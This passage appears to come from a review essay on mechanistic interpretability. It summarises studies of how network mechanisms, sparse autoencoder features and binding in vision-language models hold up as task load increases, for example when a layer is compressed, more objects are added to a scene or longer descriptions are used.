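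### Squeezing a known program

Bereska and colleagues kept the task fixed and reduced the network's number of dimensions, whereas using longer lists leaves the network unchanged. They used Tracr, which compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program reverses a sequence, turning "123" into "321", and the other sorts a sequence, turning "213" into "123". Because a person wrote each program, researchers know the mechanism before they begin.

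They compressed models by replacing their activations x with ReLU(WᵀWx), where W is a learned matrix with fewer rows than x has dimensions. This has the same form as the toy model of superposition. They added the ReLU, which Tracr's original compression method lacked, so that the network could remove small false readings. They also made the same measurements on transformers of matching design that had learned the tasks from scratch.

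Both kinds of model had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, as estimated from the entropy of SAE activations. The compiled reversal model started with 45 dimensions, so its ratio of effective features to dimensions, F/d, was about 0.3. As the layer narrowed, F stayed about the same, so the ratio rose towards 1 but not past it. When the layer narrowed further, F fell in step with d, performance got worse, and eventually the model could no longer do the task.

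In the toy models, by contrast, networks squeezed 20 features into 5 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues think sequence tasks probably differ because they lack sparsity. Reversing a sequence requires much the same information on every input, so most features are active most of the time. In a toy model with two features, each active with probability 0.9, storing both in one dimension gives an average squared error of 0.27, while dropping one gives only 0.0975. Superposition then increases the error, so the network has to drop a feature that the task requires.

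The same researchers take the match between F and d as indirect evidence that F measures a real limit on capacity. The match might instead reflect a limitation of the SAE, which relies on sparsity to find overlapping directions. If features are nearly always active, it may fail to detect more directions than there are dimensions, even where the network has them. The loss of performance is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the SAE. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and it comes from two small tasks.

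Bereska and colleagues found a more gradual curve in their experiments with dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so a network has to store information redundantly. In networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, increasing the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 steadily lowered both accuracy and the effective number of features, which fell by up to half. The drop in features was sharpest in the narrow networks. They suggest that redundant copies take up space, leaving room for fewer features.

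In both experiments, F falls when a network runs short of capacity. A low or falling F/d therefore does not prove that a network has capacity to spare, and it needs to be read alongside performance. Neither experiment measures how well a proposed mechanism explains the network, although the compiled models would be well suited to this. Researchers could swap the known program's variables at each width and test whether the program still describes the network just before performance drops.

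### Objects in an image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have trouble with scenes that contain many objects. For example, they may report a blue circle in an image of a blue square and a red circle. This is called a binding error because the model binds a feature to the wrong object.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) followed a mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B as scenes became harder. The model is given a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that describes all but one, and must describe the last. They first identified the mechanism in scenes with two objects, where some attention heads compute the position of the undescribed object and heads in later layers use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. With four objects, swapping the position signals of two objects made the model name the other object's colour 93 to 99% of the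 time.

They then compared grids of 9 and 16 objects. In one version the objects were as distinct as possible, and in the other they shared a small set of colours and shapes. Where objects shared features, the model's activations represented position less clearly. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers replaced the last token's state with the average state for the same target position in the distinct version.

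| | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, position state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 objects | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovers about half of the accuracy lost to shared features, so a weak position signal accounts for a good part of the extra errors, and the rest need another explanation. The replacement does not address the 20-point drop between 9 and 16 distinct objects. Image size also increases with grid size, so that drop may not be due to the number of objects alone, and two grid sizes are too few to tell a gradual decline from a sudden one.

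These results are also evidence against measuring load by the number of different features in a scene. The 9 distinct objects have nine colours and nine shapes, 18 features in all. The 9 objects with shared features have only three colours and three shapes, yet the model makes more errors on them. Errors seem to depend on how easily one object can be mistaken for another, which is closer to a measure of overlap than to a count of features.

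Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured that overlap directly in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each combination of colour and shape, they averaged a model's activations over images containing only that object, subtracted the overall mean, and scaled the result to length 1. They checked the method by swapping colour vectors while the models processed photographs, and the models reported the new colour in 85 to 96% of trials. Swapping directions from ordinary linear probes worked in only 3.7% of trials in two of the three models.

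In the main test, a model must detect whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, is among 2 to 40 shapes in an image. The researchers grouped the trials by the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of any other object in the image, then plotted accuracy for each group. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity rose in all three models, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Similar objects increased both missed targets and false detections.

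This is close to a load curve with an internal measure on its horizontal axis, and the measure comes from different images than the score. But the highest similarity tends to rise with the number of objects. With six colours and six shapes, a target shares one feature with 10 of the other 35 combinations. If the other objects are random, the chance that one of them shares a feature with the target is 29%, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 97%. The number of objects could therefore explain part of the curve, and plotting a separate curve for each number would show how much. The correlations are also between averages over groups of trials, so they overstate how well similarity predicts a single answer.

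A second test compares two measures for the horizontal axis, distance on a standard colour wheel and similarity between the model's own colour vectors. The models were given 4 to 12 coloured squares and chose the one closest to a given colour. Savietto and colleagues used each measure to predict the margin by which a model preferred its answer. The internal measure correlated with the margin at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel. The two were about equally good at predicting which square the model would choose, at 67 to 75%, so the internal measure's advantage appeared only in the continuous score.

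A model can also lower its load by dealing with objects one at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B directs most of its attention to objects that share a feature with the target. The paper also examines models trained to "point", which write down each object's coordinates in turn before answering. In one of these, Molmo-7B, internal attention moved from object to object along with the written coordinates, and swapping one object's attention pattern for another's changed the coordinates the model wrote. The paper reports that teaching other models to point eliminated binding errors. A model that points has fewer objects to keep apart at each step, so the number of objects in an input can be a poor guide to the load a mechanism faces.

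### Harder variants and unfamiliar combinations

Research on circuits more often compares variants of a task than levels of load. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study by Sun in which models that used consistent circuits across variants of an input also performed better on longer and more complex inputs. This suggests that a circuit that changes as inputs get longer would be a warning sign. In the list task, however, a change in the balance of mechanisms helps the model find the right answer. The two findings are compatible if the model keeps using the same components and only their influence varies.

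The same paper describes a test of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences with the right name. The test used prompts on which the circuit's proposed algorithm should fail, but the model used all the same components and only added some connections between them. So an explanation can still be right about which components matter on harder inputs when it is no longer right about what they compute. Mean ablation also inflated the circuit's performance relative to the full model in this test.

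Transfer tests need a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* scores a circuit from one variant on a second variant, and compares it with a circuit found on that second variant. It counts the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the variation from resampling. A load experiment would similarly compare the short-prompt circuit with one found on long prompts. If both score badly at high load, the problem is not specific to the original explanation, and circuits of that size may be inadequate there.

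SAE latents can also change as a description grows. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added up to five adjectives to a noun, so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel" and so on, in 200 such sequences. At the noun's token, they measured the share of its original latents that were no longer active:

lost share = (latents active for the noun alone but not with the adjectives) / (latents active for the noun alone).

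A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stood for properties, the share of latents lost should stay near zero. A TopK SAE could not pass this test even in principle, because each new latent pushes out an old one. In synthetic data with known features, wide SAEs came close to zero. In language models, Bolik and colleagues found that the set of latents changed substantially more than the meaning did. To find out why, they checked whether a lost latent's score had slipped just below the cutoff or had become strongly negative, which they interpret as suppression.

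Describing more properties may therefore not produce a matching increase in L0, the number of active SAE latents. Either the SAE or the network could be responsible for the lost share. The noun's token takes in information from the adjectives before it, so the network itself may represent a "small, rusty, yellow shovel" differently from a shovel.

SAEs can fail on new combinations of features even when the number of active features stays the same. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on some combinations and tested them on others. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, as might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 only in testing. The SAEs did not recover the features reliably at any sparsity level or size tested. Keeping an SAE's dictionary but solving for the feature strengths afresh on each input did not solve the problem. The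 same solver recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. The activations therefore still contained enough information, and the failure came mainly from the directions the SAEs had learned.

The number of feature combinations grows quickly with load, from 6 pairs among four active features to 780 among 40. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of being new to the SAE, about 0.6% of inputs with four active features contain a new pair, compared with 54% of inputs with 40. A mechanism built from SAE latents could therefore appear to fail because of rising load when the actual cause is unfamiliar combinations. Testing familiar and unfamiliar combinations with the same number of active features would separate the two causes.

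### Task size and load inside the network

Four of these studies come closest to a load curve, and they differ in what they measured inside the network.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measured inside the network | Score | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 3 to 20 list entries | How well probes separate positions | Agreement with each mechanism after swaps | Gradual decline in the middle of the list, with a handover |
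| Bereska and colleagues | Width of the layer | Effective features per dimension | Task performance | Stable down to a limit, then decline and collapse |
| Assouel and colleagues | 9 or 16 objects, distinct or similar | Clarity of the position signal | Accuracy, with and without a repaired signal | Lower with more objects, but only two sizes |
| Savietto and colleagues | 2 to 40 shapes | Overlap between the target and the most similar other object | Accuracy | Steady decline |

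Only Gur-Arieh and colleagues track a mechanism's fidelity over many levels, and they plot it against task size. Their probes show that positions become harder to separate, but don't measure how many features are active or how much interference reaches the reading. Bereska and colleagues and Savietto and colleagues measure load inside the network, but they plot it against task performance. Their plots don't show whether an explanation fails before the model does, at the same point, or not at all.

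None of these studies plots the fidelity of a mechanism in a large model against several internal measures of load, such as k, effective dimensionality and estimated interference, though one may exist elsewhere. The list task would suit such a study because its swaps already give a fidelity score at every length, and researchers could record all three measures at the last token in the same runs.
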